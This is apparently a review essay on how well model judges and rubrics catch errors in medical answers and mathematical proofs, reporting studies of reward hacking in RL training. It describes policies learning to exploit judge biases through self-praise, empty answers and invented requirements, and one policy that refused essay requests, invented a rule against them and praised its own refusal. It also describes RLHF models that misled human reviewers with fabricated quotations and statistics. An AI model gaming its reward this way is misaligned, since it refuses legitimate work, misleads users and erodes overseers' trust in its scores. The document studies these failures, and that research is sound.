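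Reviewers agreed about dosage and threshold errors. In all 18 reviews of each type, they said that the change could affect the patient's care. For the aspirin error, a medical student and a physiotherapist separately pointed out the danger to the child, and the student named Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious reaction to aspirin in children.

The figures for single types are rough because each type has only nine pairs. The clinicians also saw the original, the altered version and the place where they differed, so the review measured how much they thought each error mattered, not whether they could find it.

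### Which errors changed the score

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| *LiveMedBench* | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

A tie was the most common result on all three benchmarks. It almost always meant that no verdict had changed, since changes cancelled each other out in only 1.2% of the pairs in a separate check. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, did barely better than chance.

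On HealthBench, the original answer beat the altered one in more than half of the pairs for only three of the 13 error types: under-triage (telling a patient who needs care to wait), treatment errors and missed contraindications. The last column of the next table gives the share of altered answers for which no criterion written for the question covered the changed content.

| Type of error | Reviews calling it consequential | Original scored higher | Tie | No relevant criterion |
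|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% |
| Treatment error | 94.4% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 94.4% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% |
| Dosage error | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% |
| Threshold error | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% |

Dosage and threshold errors, on which the clinicians were unanimous, were among the errors detected least well. The paired AUROC was 0.541 for dosage errors and 0.518 for threshold errors, and neither was reliably above chance. The altered version scored higher in 11.6% of dosage pairs and 12.3% of threshold pairs. Part of this is noise in the judging. When the team regraded the same HealthBench answers on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs, although the overall results hardly moved.

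Changing the models had little effect on the pattern. Three different models used to inject errors gave paired AUROCs between 0.599 and 0.611. Two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, scored 0.656 and 0.619 on a set of pairs where GPT-4.1 scored 0.608, and a tie was still the most common outcome for each. A better judge helped with some types of error but not with threshold errors, where all three judges scored between 0.537 and 0.549.

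The model that wrote the original answer mattered more. Errors were easier to detect in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model, than in answers from o3. The original won 46.7% of pairs for OpenBioLLM-70B and 30.8% for o3. OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were less than half as long as o3's, and length accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the differences between answer models. Training on rubrics tends to lengthen answers, so it may also make errors harder to detect, but nobody has tested this.

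### Specific criteria and general ones

The last column of the table suggests why the types of error differ so much. A physician who reads that a patient has chest pain can foresee that urgency will matter and write a criterion about calling an ambulance. A threshold error is harder to foresee, because the physician would have to guess which numbers will be wrong in an answer that hasn't been written yet, and state the right value for each. Fabricated evidence is harder still, because the answer can cite countless nonexistent studies.

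A specific criterion helps when it deals with the right fact, but its author has to have anticipated that fact. A general criterion such as "is medically accurate" covers all errors in principle but relies on the judge to recognise them. Most HealthBench criteria belong to one question, while about 14% come from a list of 34 that physicians agreed on in advance and applied wherever they fitted. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 87.6% of the question-specific criteria but on only 70.7% of the shared ones. The shared criteria separated pairs involving treatment errors or needless urgency about as well as the specific criteria that dealt with the changed content, but they did no better than chance on dosage and threshold errors.

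Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. In their data, even the criteria that dealt with the changed content had a paired AUROC of only 0.616 for dosage errors and 0.638 for threshold errors. One likely reason is that a criterion counted as relevant to a dosage error if it referred to the drug, even if it didn't state the dose. The haemophilia criterion described earlier, for example, doesn't state the dose but would still count as relevant.

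Adding more criteria did not solve the problem either. Long HealthBench rubrics produced fewer ties than short ones, but some of the extra verdicts favored the version with the error. The original won about 88% of untied pairs when the rubric had two to six criteria, but only about 68% when it had 16 or more. The paired AUROC was nearly the same in both groups.

How a rubric groups requirements into criteria also affects the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* split criteria that bundle several requirements into equally weighted parts, without changing the answers or the judge. Scores shifted, though much less on *LiveMedBench* than on the benchmark tested first, and in the opposite direction on a mental-health benchmark. Bundling can also hide an error. If the original answer already fails one part of a bundled criterion, it gets no credit for that criterion, so introducing a wrong dose in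 another part cannot lower the criterion's score.

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for rubrics in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*. Their system searches medical websites, breaks what it finds into single facts, writes a rubric from them and checks the rubric for gaps. They also tested it on HealthBench answers with one planted error and report an AUROC of 0.977, compared with the 0.599 that Farrow and colleagues found for the physicians' rubrics.

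The two tests differ in ways that favour the higher figure. Chen and colleagues planted errors such as dropping a warning sign, changing the urgency of care or removing a contraindication, which resemble the types that ordinary rubrics detect best. According to Farrow and colleagues, the model that planted them also had instructions to contradict the rubric, so a relevant criterion always existed. The judge appears to have seen both answers together, which makes a single difference easier to spot, whereas during training a judge usually scores each answer alone. The generated rubrics also covered only half of the requirements in the physicians' rubrics. Searching for evidence may well produce better criteria, but the 0.977 doesn't measure how well the resulting rubric handles an error its author did not foresee.

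### Two attempted repairs

The simplest fix is to tell the judge what to look for. Farrow and colleagues turned the descriptions of the 13 error types into 13 negative criteria worth −7 points each and applied them to the HealthBench answers. GPT-4.1 marked the right criterion for 90.6% of the answers with fabricated evidence, 86.4% of those with needless urgency and 61.8% of those with treatment errors, but for only 30.8% of those with dosage errors, 16.7% of those with threshold errors and 2.2% of those with omissions. Most of the criteria were almost never marked on the original answers, but the one for failing to seek more information was marked on 45% of them.

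The 90.6% was misleading. The team took 30 of the answers with invented studies and replaced those studies with real ones published after 2024. The judge still called 29 of the 30 fabricated, sometimes because it thought the publication date was in the future. It made the same mistake in 8 of 10 cases with real studies published before 2024. The judge was mostly reacting to citations it didn't recognise. Training against this criterion would discourage a policy from citing recent research, whether or not the research was real.

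The other repair was to check claims against outside evidence, using a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one, and decided whether the results supported it. The researchers ran this on 380 HealthBench pairs with equal rubric scores, excluding errors of omission because they leave no claim to check.

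The planted error appeared among the extracted claims in 88.7% of cases, and the checker marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it flagged about 78% of the errors that had left the rubric score unchanged. When a dosage error appeared among the claims, the checker marked it as unsupported 93.8% of the time. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes by o3, since nobody had verified its answers. Others were probably false alarms, because the checker had instructions to mark a claim as unsupported whenever the search results didn't address it, even if it judged the claim to be true.

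A reward built on this checker would therefore penalise many good answers along with the bad ones. More reliable sources might reduce the false alarms. The team considered MedScore, a medical fact-checker, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and verifying them all with GPT-4.1 would have exceeded their budget.

### What follows for training

Training can't correct an error that leaves the score unchanged, so the effect on a policy would depend on the type of error. On HealthBench, the original answer won 72.8% of the under-triage pairs and lost 3.7%, so a policy trained on such rubrics would probably learn to send patients to hospital when they need it. For threshold errors, the original won 15.8% of the pairs and lost 12.3%, so the policy would learn almost nothing from them.

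The experiment doesn't show that training makes doses worse, because Farrow and colleagues trained no policy, and a policy may already get most doses right from earlier training. They planted one error in each answer, choosing roughly the kinds that earlier studies had documented. Their rates therefore describe what happens when an error of a given type occurs, not how often a policy makes it. They also acknowledge that planted errors represent real outputs less well than natural ones.

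A direct check would have clinicians mark the errors in ordinary answers, then test whether those errors lowered the rubric score. No one seems to have published such a study yet. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest, because the errors in their policy's answers arose during training. But the models rated the factual correctness of whole answers, so their ratings can't show which errors the rubric failed to penalize. The team also compared its judges with medical experts only on criteria with positive weight, leaving out the negative criteria, which list the errors the rubric's writers foresaw.

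## Does confident style win over model judges and readers without the expertise?

Farrow and colleagues changed the facts in an answer, kept its style, and found that the score usually stayed the same. A score can also go up when the style changes and the facts stay the same. A *judge bias* is a tendency to give credit for a feature that doesn't make the answer better. The table lists five common ones, with invented examples from an answer about metformin.

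| Bias | What earns the undeserved credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More text with the same content | The advice about kidney function appears three times in different words |
| Formatting | Headings, bold type, bullet points | Two plain sentences become a table with a summary |
| Certainty | Flat statements in place of hedged ones | The word "probably" disappears from a claim that the evidence only partly supports |
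| Self-praise | The answer's own claim to be right or complete | A closing line declares that the answer covers everything the patient asked |
| Authority | A claim of expertise, or a citation | The answer presents itself as a specialist's opinion, or credits a dose to a guideline |

Anyone can spot and delete padding, decoration and self-praise. Certainty and authority are harder to judge, because good specialists also write confidently and cite guidelines. A reader has to know the facts to tell whether the confidence is deserved.

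### Why training amplifies a small bias

The analysis in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* splits the judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random variation between gradings. Reward hacking means that the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

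A small bias in a judge's scores can affect training even when the noise is larger. Suppose two answers to the same question are equally good, but one praises itself, which raises its score from this judge by 0.05, while noise can move either score by up to 0.2. The plain answer will often win a single comparison. Over many thousands of comparisons, the noise helps each side about equally, while the 0.05 always helps the self-praising answer. The training algorithm compares answers to the same question, so only the differences between their scores matter. When a policy's answers are all about equally good, a small bias can be the most consistent difference between those scores.

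Since nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, the experimenters planted a bias of their own, whose size they knew.

### Which planted biases did a policy find first?

The experimenters used two judges, copies of the same 27-billion-parameter model. One scored answers normally. The other looked only for one feature and added 0.5 to the reward when that feature was present. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy started to collect the bonus instead of improving. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on health questions from HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The four planted preferences were for particular words or phrases, courteous closing remarks, a three-part layout, and self-praise.

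Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. It is counted as starting at the first training step where the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. The "odds ratio" in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany successful answers. The last column gives the starting point estimated by a simple monitor, a language model that read three answers at each of 16 points in training.

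| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Courteous closings | 1.02 | 68 | Missed |
| Health | Particular phrases | 0.91 | 91 | Missed |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 169 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 283 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | Missed |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 332 |

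The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. Self-praise was rare in good answers, so the policy took longest to find it. Once the policy had found a bias, the feature usually grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, but the three-part layout spread more slowly. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained policy managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

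Self-praise was discovered late but still did harm. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

The monitor missed all three health runs, even when it could see the reward. A courteous closing looks normal in a single medical reply, and the pattern shows only when someone compares early answers with late ones. An automated agent that made such comparisons and could write its own statistics programs detected all six runs. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total. People could also see the features. Five of the researchers labelled 120 answers from four of the runs without knowing when in training each answer came from, and at least four of the five agreed on 84% of them. They had a definition of the feature to look for and did not have to judge whether the medical advice was sound.

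The experiment simplifies real training. A bonus that depends on whether one feature is present is cleaner than a natural bias, although the order of discovery held when the experimenters changed the size of the bonus. None of the four preferences was for certainty or authority, the two that are hardest to separate from good writing.

### Which flaws in a real judge will a policy exploit?

A developer who finds several flaws in a judge needs to know which of them matter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests a way to predict this before training starts. The tasks were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one. The experimenters studied 14 kinds of empty answer that earlier researchers had collected, such as a single symbol, a claim of authority with no working, and an assertion that the answer is provable with no proof. They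 measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. Since each training step used 256 answers, the number of rewarded empty answers to expect per step is

$$\text{exposure}=256\times p\times a$$

where $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are of this kind and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

One small mathematics judge accepted the unproven assertion on 90% of problems and the claim of authority on 61%, but in the runs that tested this pair, the policy exploited the claim of authority first. The judge's acceptance rates alone would suggest the opposite order, but exposure also depends on how often the policy uses each tactic. If the policy makes the unproven assertion in 0.5% of its answers and the claim of authority in 2%, the exposures are about 1.2 and 3.1, so we would expect the policy to exploit the claim of authority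 first.

Empty answers took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind to take over was the one with the highest exposure, as the rule predicts. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in 6 of the 12, and those based only on the policy's habits were right in 2. In six further runs, predictions recorded before training were right every time. The rule predicts only the first exploit. In several runs another kind, which the judge accepted more readily, later replaced it.

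All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the group, each accepted answer pushes the policy with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The strength is 1.62 when the judge accepts two answers out of eight and 0.54 when it accepts six. An empty answer that passes on a hard problem therefore counts about three times as much as one that passes on an easy problem. The same would probably apply to specialist questions that a policy rarely answers well, though the experiment covered only mathematics.

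The policy rarely found the flaws on its own. It gave one of the 14 kinds of empty answer only 19 times in 174,760 answers, too rarely for exploitation to start within the 300 training steps. The experimenters had to add examples to an earlier training stage, and these made up about a quarter of the data in some runs and 3% to 3.8% in others. The flaws can also be fixed, since a small model built specially to check answers accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems. A larger model is not enough by itself, as a general model with 35 billion parameters accepted a lone symbol on about 85% of problems. Fixed rules and the answer key could easily catch all of these empty answers, so no mathematician had to read them.

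### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score is harder to fool. They used GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, as the ground truth. It scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, some by reasoning first and others by giving the score at once. They then trained three small policies with the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

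Judges that reasoned and judges that did not looked almost equally good on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a judge with 14 billion parameters that did not reason scored 87.8, and one with 8 billion that did scored 89.3. In training, they led to very different results. Policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually got close to full marks from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving the judge a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each question raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

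The policies trained with reasoning judges got much better scores from GPT-OSS-120B, but the researchers found a trick when they read the answers. The scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. When a user asked for an essay on which habits to change in order to succeed, the policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, marked its reply as finished, and added a note praising the refusal. It used the same trick in all 100 answers the researchers inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to catch it.

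The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. On its creative-writing questions, the policy, which has only 8 billion parameters, won 89.6% of comparisons, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It won only 39.1% on the harder general questions. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 86.2% on those, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. This policy made up requirements in its answers and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark down the other answer.

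Both judges date from 2025, and newer models may resist these tricks better. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B as their standard of truth, so they would have reported a success if they hadn't read the answers. Reading them took no special knowledge, since anyone can tell a refusal from an essay.

### Errors that read well

An engineer can search an answer for self-praise, invented rules and lone symbols, and a careful reader without subject knowledge can recognise them. A wrong claim in good prose has no such visible sign. An answer that recommends ten times the correct dose is still wrong after every boast and heading is removed, but a lay reader who doesn't know the correct dose, or a model judge without that information, has only the style to go by.

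The best-known experiment on human readers is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgments or from a model that imitates them. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The team trained the models with rewards meant to resemble ordinary human judgment, and had people judge whether answers from before and after training were correct.

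Thirty-five freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They could read the story and had three minutes per answer. Ten computing or electronics students judged the programs. They could run the code and had ten minutes per program. Judges earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
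|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgments on the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Before training, the models often defended a wrong choice with irrelevant evidence or contradicted themselves halfway through. After training, their arguments were consistent and included invented quotations and statistics. One reader accepted a wrong answer because of the invented statistics. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and the wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote.

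More than 70% of the readers, and nine of the ten students, made more mistakes after the model was trained. They had not simply become careless, since the readers used the full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The students were experienced Python programmers and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs, so expertise helps only if reviewers have time to use it.

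### A challenge to the result

Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment. In the reading task, the model that assigned the reward saw only the question, the two choices and the argument. It never saw the story, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being correct. The policy saw the story cut to 482 tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still held enough to answer the questions, it answered no for 86% to 88% of them. In their reruns, the trained policies gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers.

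The critics then repeated the version that used general chat preferences, with the full story, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but brought back the shortened and missing stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore seems to have depended on several details together. Instructions were also cut off in roughly a third of the programming cases, but the critics did not rerun that task or the human study.

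Wen and colleagues replied that they left the story out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. The paper did not mention this choice, and without the story the experiment is weak evidence about training in general. It may still fairly represent cases where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. A reward model that has never seen the story, like a judge that doesn't know the pharmacology, can distinguish a convincing argument from a clumsy one but can't determine whether it is true. The critique also concerns how the misleading answers were produced, so it doesn't affect the finding that people with three minutes accepted about two thirds of the polished wrong answers.

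### How much does expertise help?

The experiment by Wen and colleagues did not compare readers with different levels of expertise, which they list as a limitation. The usual evidence for a gap between experts and other skilled people comes from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field answered about 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered about 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four choices would give 25%.

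The gap is large, but GPQA was built to produce one, since its designers paid question writers a bonus when people outside the field got a question wrong. The experts were also wrong about a third of the time, though they later recognised some of their errors as slips. Language models have since passed the experts' score, so GPQA no longer shows that a model judge knows less than a specialist. It still suggests that an intelligent reader with a search engine can't quickly make up for a lack of training that takes years.

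GPQA also asked people to find the right answer, whereas a reviewer has to notice that a finished answer is wrong. Finding the answer may be harder, because a reviewer can look up each claim separately. But a well-written wrong answer makes the reviewer more likely to accept its conclusion, which a bare list of choices does not do.

The human evidence is therefore only moderately strong. Wen and colleagues tested persuasive wrong answers on 45 people without varying their expertise. GPQA varied expertise but used no persuasive answers. Neither study gave specialists and lay readers the same polished errors and equal time. Mathematics comes closer to such a test, because a specialist can follow a proof that looks complete and find the failing step.

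## What do mathematicians find in proofs that model graders accept?

Each statement in a mathematical proof must follow from earlier ones or from results that mathematicians have already proved. One false step leaves the conclusion unproved, though somebody may be able to repair the proof, so a judge has to notice a single bad line among forty good ones. Adding up points for correct parts therefore suits proofs badly, whereas a medical answer with one weak sentence can still help a patient.

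### A short proof with a hidden gap

Here is a claim from university analysis. Let $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ be continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. If $f_n(x)$ tends to 0 at every point $x$ as $n$ grows, then the integrals of these functions (the areas under their graphs) also tend to 0.

1. A continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, so there is a number $M$ with $|f_n(x)|\le M$ for all $x$.
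2. The bounded convergence theorem says that if functions bounded by $M$ converge at every point, their integrals converge to the integral of the limit.
3. The limit here is the zero function, whose integral is 0, so the integrals tend to 0.

The claim is false, although each step reads well and the theorem is real and correctly stated. Step 1 gives each function its own bound, but step 2 needs a single bound that works for all of them. Using the letter $M$ for both makes the difference easy to miss. For a counterexample, let $f_n$ (for $n\ge 2$) be a triangular spike that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to height $n$ at $x=1/n$, falls back to 0 at $x=2/n$, and stays there. At any fixed point the values are 0 once the spike is narrow enough, yet every spike has area ½ × 2/n × n = 1.

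An analyst would probably catch this error quickly, because analysts habitually check a theorem's conditions and the spike is a standard counterexample. Someone who checks only that each sentence sounds right would pass the proof. If the problem had added that no function exceeds 10 in absolute value, the same steps would be a correct proof with $M=10$. A rubric that rewards showing boundedness, naming the theorem and drawing the conclusion would give both versions full marks.

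### Olympiad proofs

The first careful comparisons of human and model graders used school competitions, where the problems are hard but the solutions are short. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), eleven models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each. Four experts graded the proofs, with each problem worth 7 points. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and most scored below 5%.

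Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 admitted that it had no rigorous solution. The experts often found that a model had skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial.

Petrov and colleagues then tried models as graders, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The experts had given o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. The newer o4-mini came much closer to the experts' scores but gave 41.3% more points to answers from OpenAI's models, which include o4-mini itself.

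Those models are now old, and their scores are only of historical interest. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely what a grader needs. Five experts marked 435 model-written proofs of competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Several models then marked the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table gives the average of the model's mark minus the experts' mark, so a positive number means that the model's marks were too high on average.

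| Model grader | Problem and proof only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every grader was too generous when given only general instructions. The marking scheme corrected this far more than a reference solution did, probably because it lists the places where proofs of the problem often go wrong. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme limits the mark to 5 if a key lemma is flawed and to 3 if the argument stops after an early step. It deducts a point if the proof never uses the fact that two roots are different, and it gives no marks for merely stating theorems.

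A language model wrote these marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The best grader combined a strong model, a marking scheme, a reference solution and repeated gradings, and its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. The proofs it chose as the best of 16 averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for proofs chosen by human marks and 2.48 for proofs chosen by a simple correct-or-incorrect grader.

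*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study in which thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their country's selection for it. They could decline proofs that were too convoluted or outside their expertise, and they flagged fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain.

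Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, the two agree with probability $(1-p)^2+p^2$, so $p$ is about 5%. The true rate may be higher, since if one judge overlooks an error, another judge is likely to miss it too. Overlooked errors, not unclear instructions, caused most of the disagreements.

GPT-5's verdict matched the human one on 90.8% of the proofs, which Dekoninck and colleagues describe as on a par with people. The comparison can't show much more than that, because even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of the human labels when 5% of them are wrong. Also, about 84% of the problems were at high-school level, and none of the models had been trained to get high grades from GPT-5 before writing the proofs.

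Checking a final answer is much easier than checking a proof. Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built two graders on Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). One compared short final answers with the known ones and agreed with experts on 791 of 800. The other graded whole proofs, using a reference solution and guidelines with four grades: 7 for correct, 6 for almost correct, 1 for mostly incorrect with some relevant results, and 0 otherwise. The gap between 1 and 6 reflects how little credit a proof deserves when its main argument fails.

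The proof grader's marks correlated well with the experts', but the team still based all its main results on human marking. A high correlation is enough for ranking models by average score, but not for a reward, because training also reinforces the proofs that the grader overrates.

That difference showed at the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that entered officially and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It generated many proofs and submitted those its panel of model verifiers rated highest. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, traditionally the hardest. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models had scored those two proofs substantially higher. A search that keeps the proofs verifiers rate highest tends to find ones they overrate,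 much as training against them does.

### University courses

Competition problems come with polished solutions and familiar marking conventions. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead tested graders on 272 problems at the late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure earned 0.25, and one with only small gaps in explanation earned 0.9, which counted as a pass.

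Seven models then graded the same proofs. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 gave marks up to 0.18 higher than the experts did, DeepSeek-V3 up to 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max up to 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. That last difference is more than the full score for a proof whose core fails. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

The experts' marks also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations, where proofs often follow a known method, but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where proofs often require constructing a new object. A generous grader would do more damage in combinatorics because it would have more bad proofs to reward.

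### Correct proofs that a grader rejects

When o3 had a marking scheme but no reference solution, it gave too few points on average, as the negative numbers in the table above show. Such a grader can mark down a valid proof for taking a route that the scheme's author did not consider. Ma and colleagues therefore told their experts to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected solution, and Gonzalez and colleagues told theirs to give full credit to any logically complete proof. A policy trained by a stricter grader would learn to imitate reference solutions, even where it had found a better argument.

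Making a grader stricter has a similar drawback. Huang, Tang and colleagues (*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, 2025) run several checks on the same proof, reject it if any check reports an error, and report a significant improvement. But suppose each check catches a real error 40% of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time, independently of the others. Eight checks would then catch 98% of the faulty proofs but also reject 34% of the correct ones.

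Graders and authors may also disagree about how much a proof can leave out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading standards. Under the standard for olympiad solutions, a missing nontrivial argument is a substantial error even if the strategy is right. Under the one for research-level solutions, the same omission is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader has no verified reason why the route fails.

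The research standard accepts concise proofs like those specialists write for each other. It also makes the grader responsible for finding the fault. A grader who didn't notice that the bounds in the spike example differ would have no verified objection and would let it pass.

Technical errors cause some wrongful rejections. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three models check each proof. In one case, two models found real flaws and the third returned a technical error, which the software stored as a rejection. The record therefore looked the same as if all three had found flaws. An engineer reading the logs can find that fault without understanding the proof.

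### What referees found in research proofs

On research problems, graders lose most of the help they get from marking schemes. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research, kept the answers encrypted for a short time, and then released them with comments. People posted AI-written solutions, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI, which submitted attempts at all ten, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

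Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the problem authors' comments on failed solutions into four types:

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Lemmas that do not exist, attributed to a real paper in topology | Looking up the paper |
| Unsupported premise | A false claim about a random field, presented as a known result | Knowing that the claim fails in three dimensions |
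| Changed problem | A solution that uses simpler polynomials than the question specifies | Comparing the definitions with the question |
| Local steps that don't fit together | A surface smoothed correctly near each corner, with no check that the smoothings agree where they overlap | Asking what the overall argument requires |

In the example of the unsupported premise, the model had to decide whether two probability distributions were equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. The correct answer was no. The model presented a false claim of equivalence as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer.

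Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the ones the problem authors had tested. They found no confirmed invented citations, but every proof depended on at least one unjustified claim. They built a simple detector that searched for phrases such as "standard argument" and used a model to judge each match. All five claims it flagged were real faults, but it found faults in only four of the eight proofs. Most of the faults it missed contained no such phrase, and several applied a real theorem where its conditions fail, as the spike example does. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common these faults are.

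In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and had 30 specialists review the 39 resulting solutions. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories.

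The referees repeatedly found solutions with meticulous detail in the routine parts and too little at the hardest step. In some, a key claim was said to follow from standard arguments, and some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A grader that gives credit for visible work may score such solutions too highly, because most of the page is correct and thorough. The referees were also impressed by an unexpected success, in which one system solved a problem about random differential equations by a new method that differed from the human proof.

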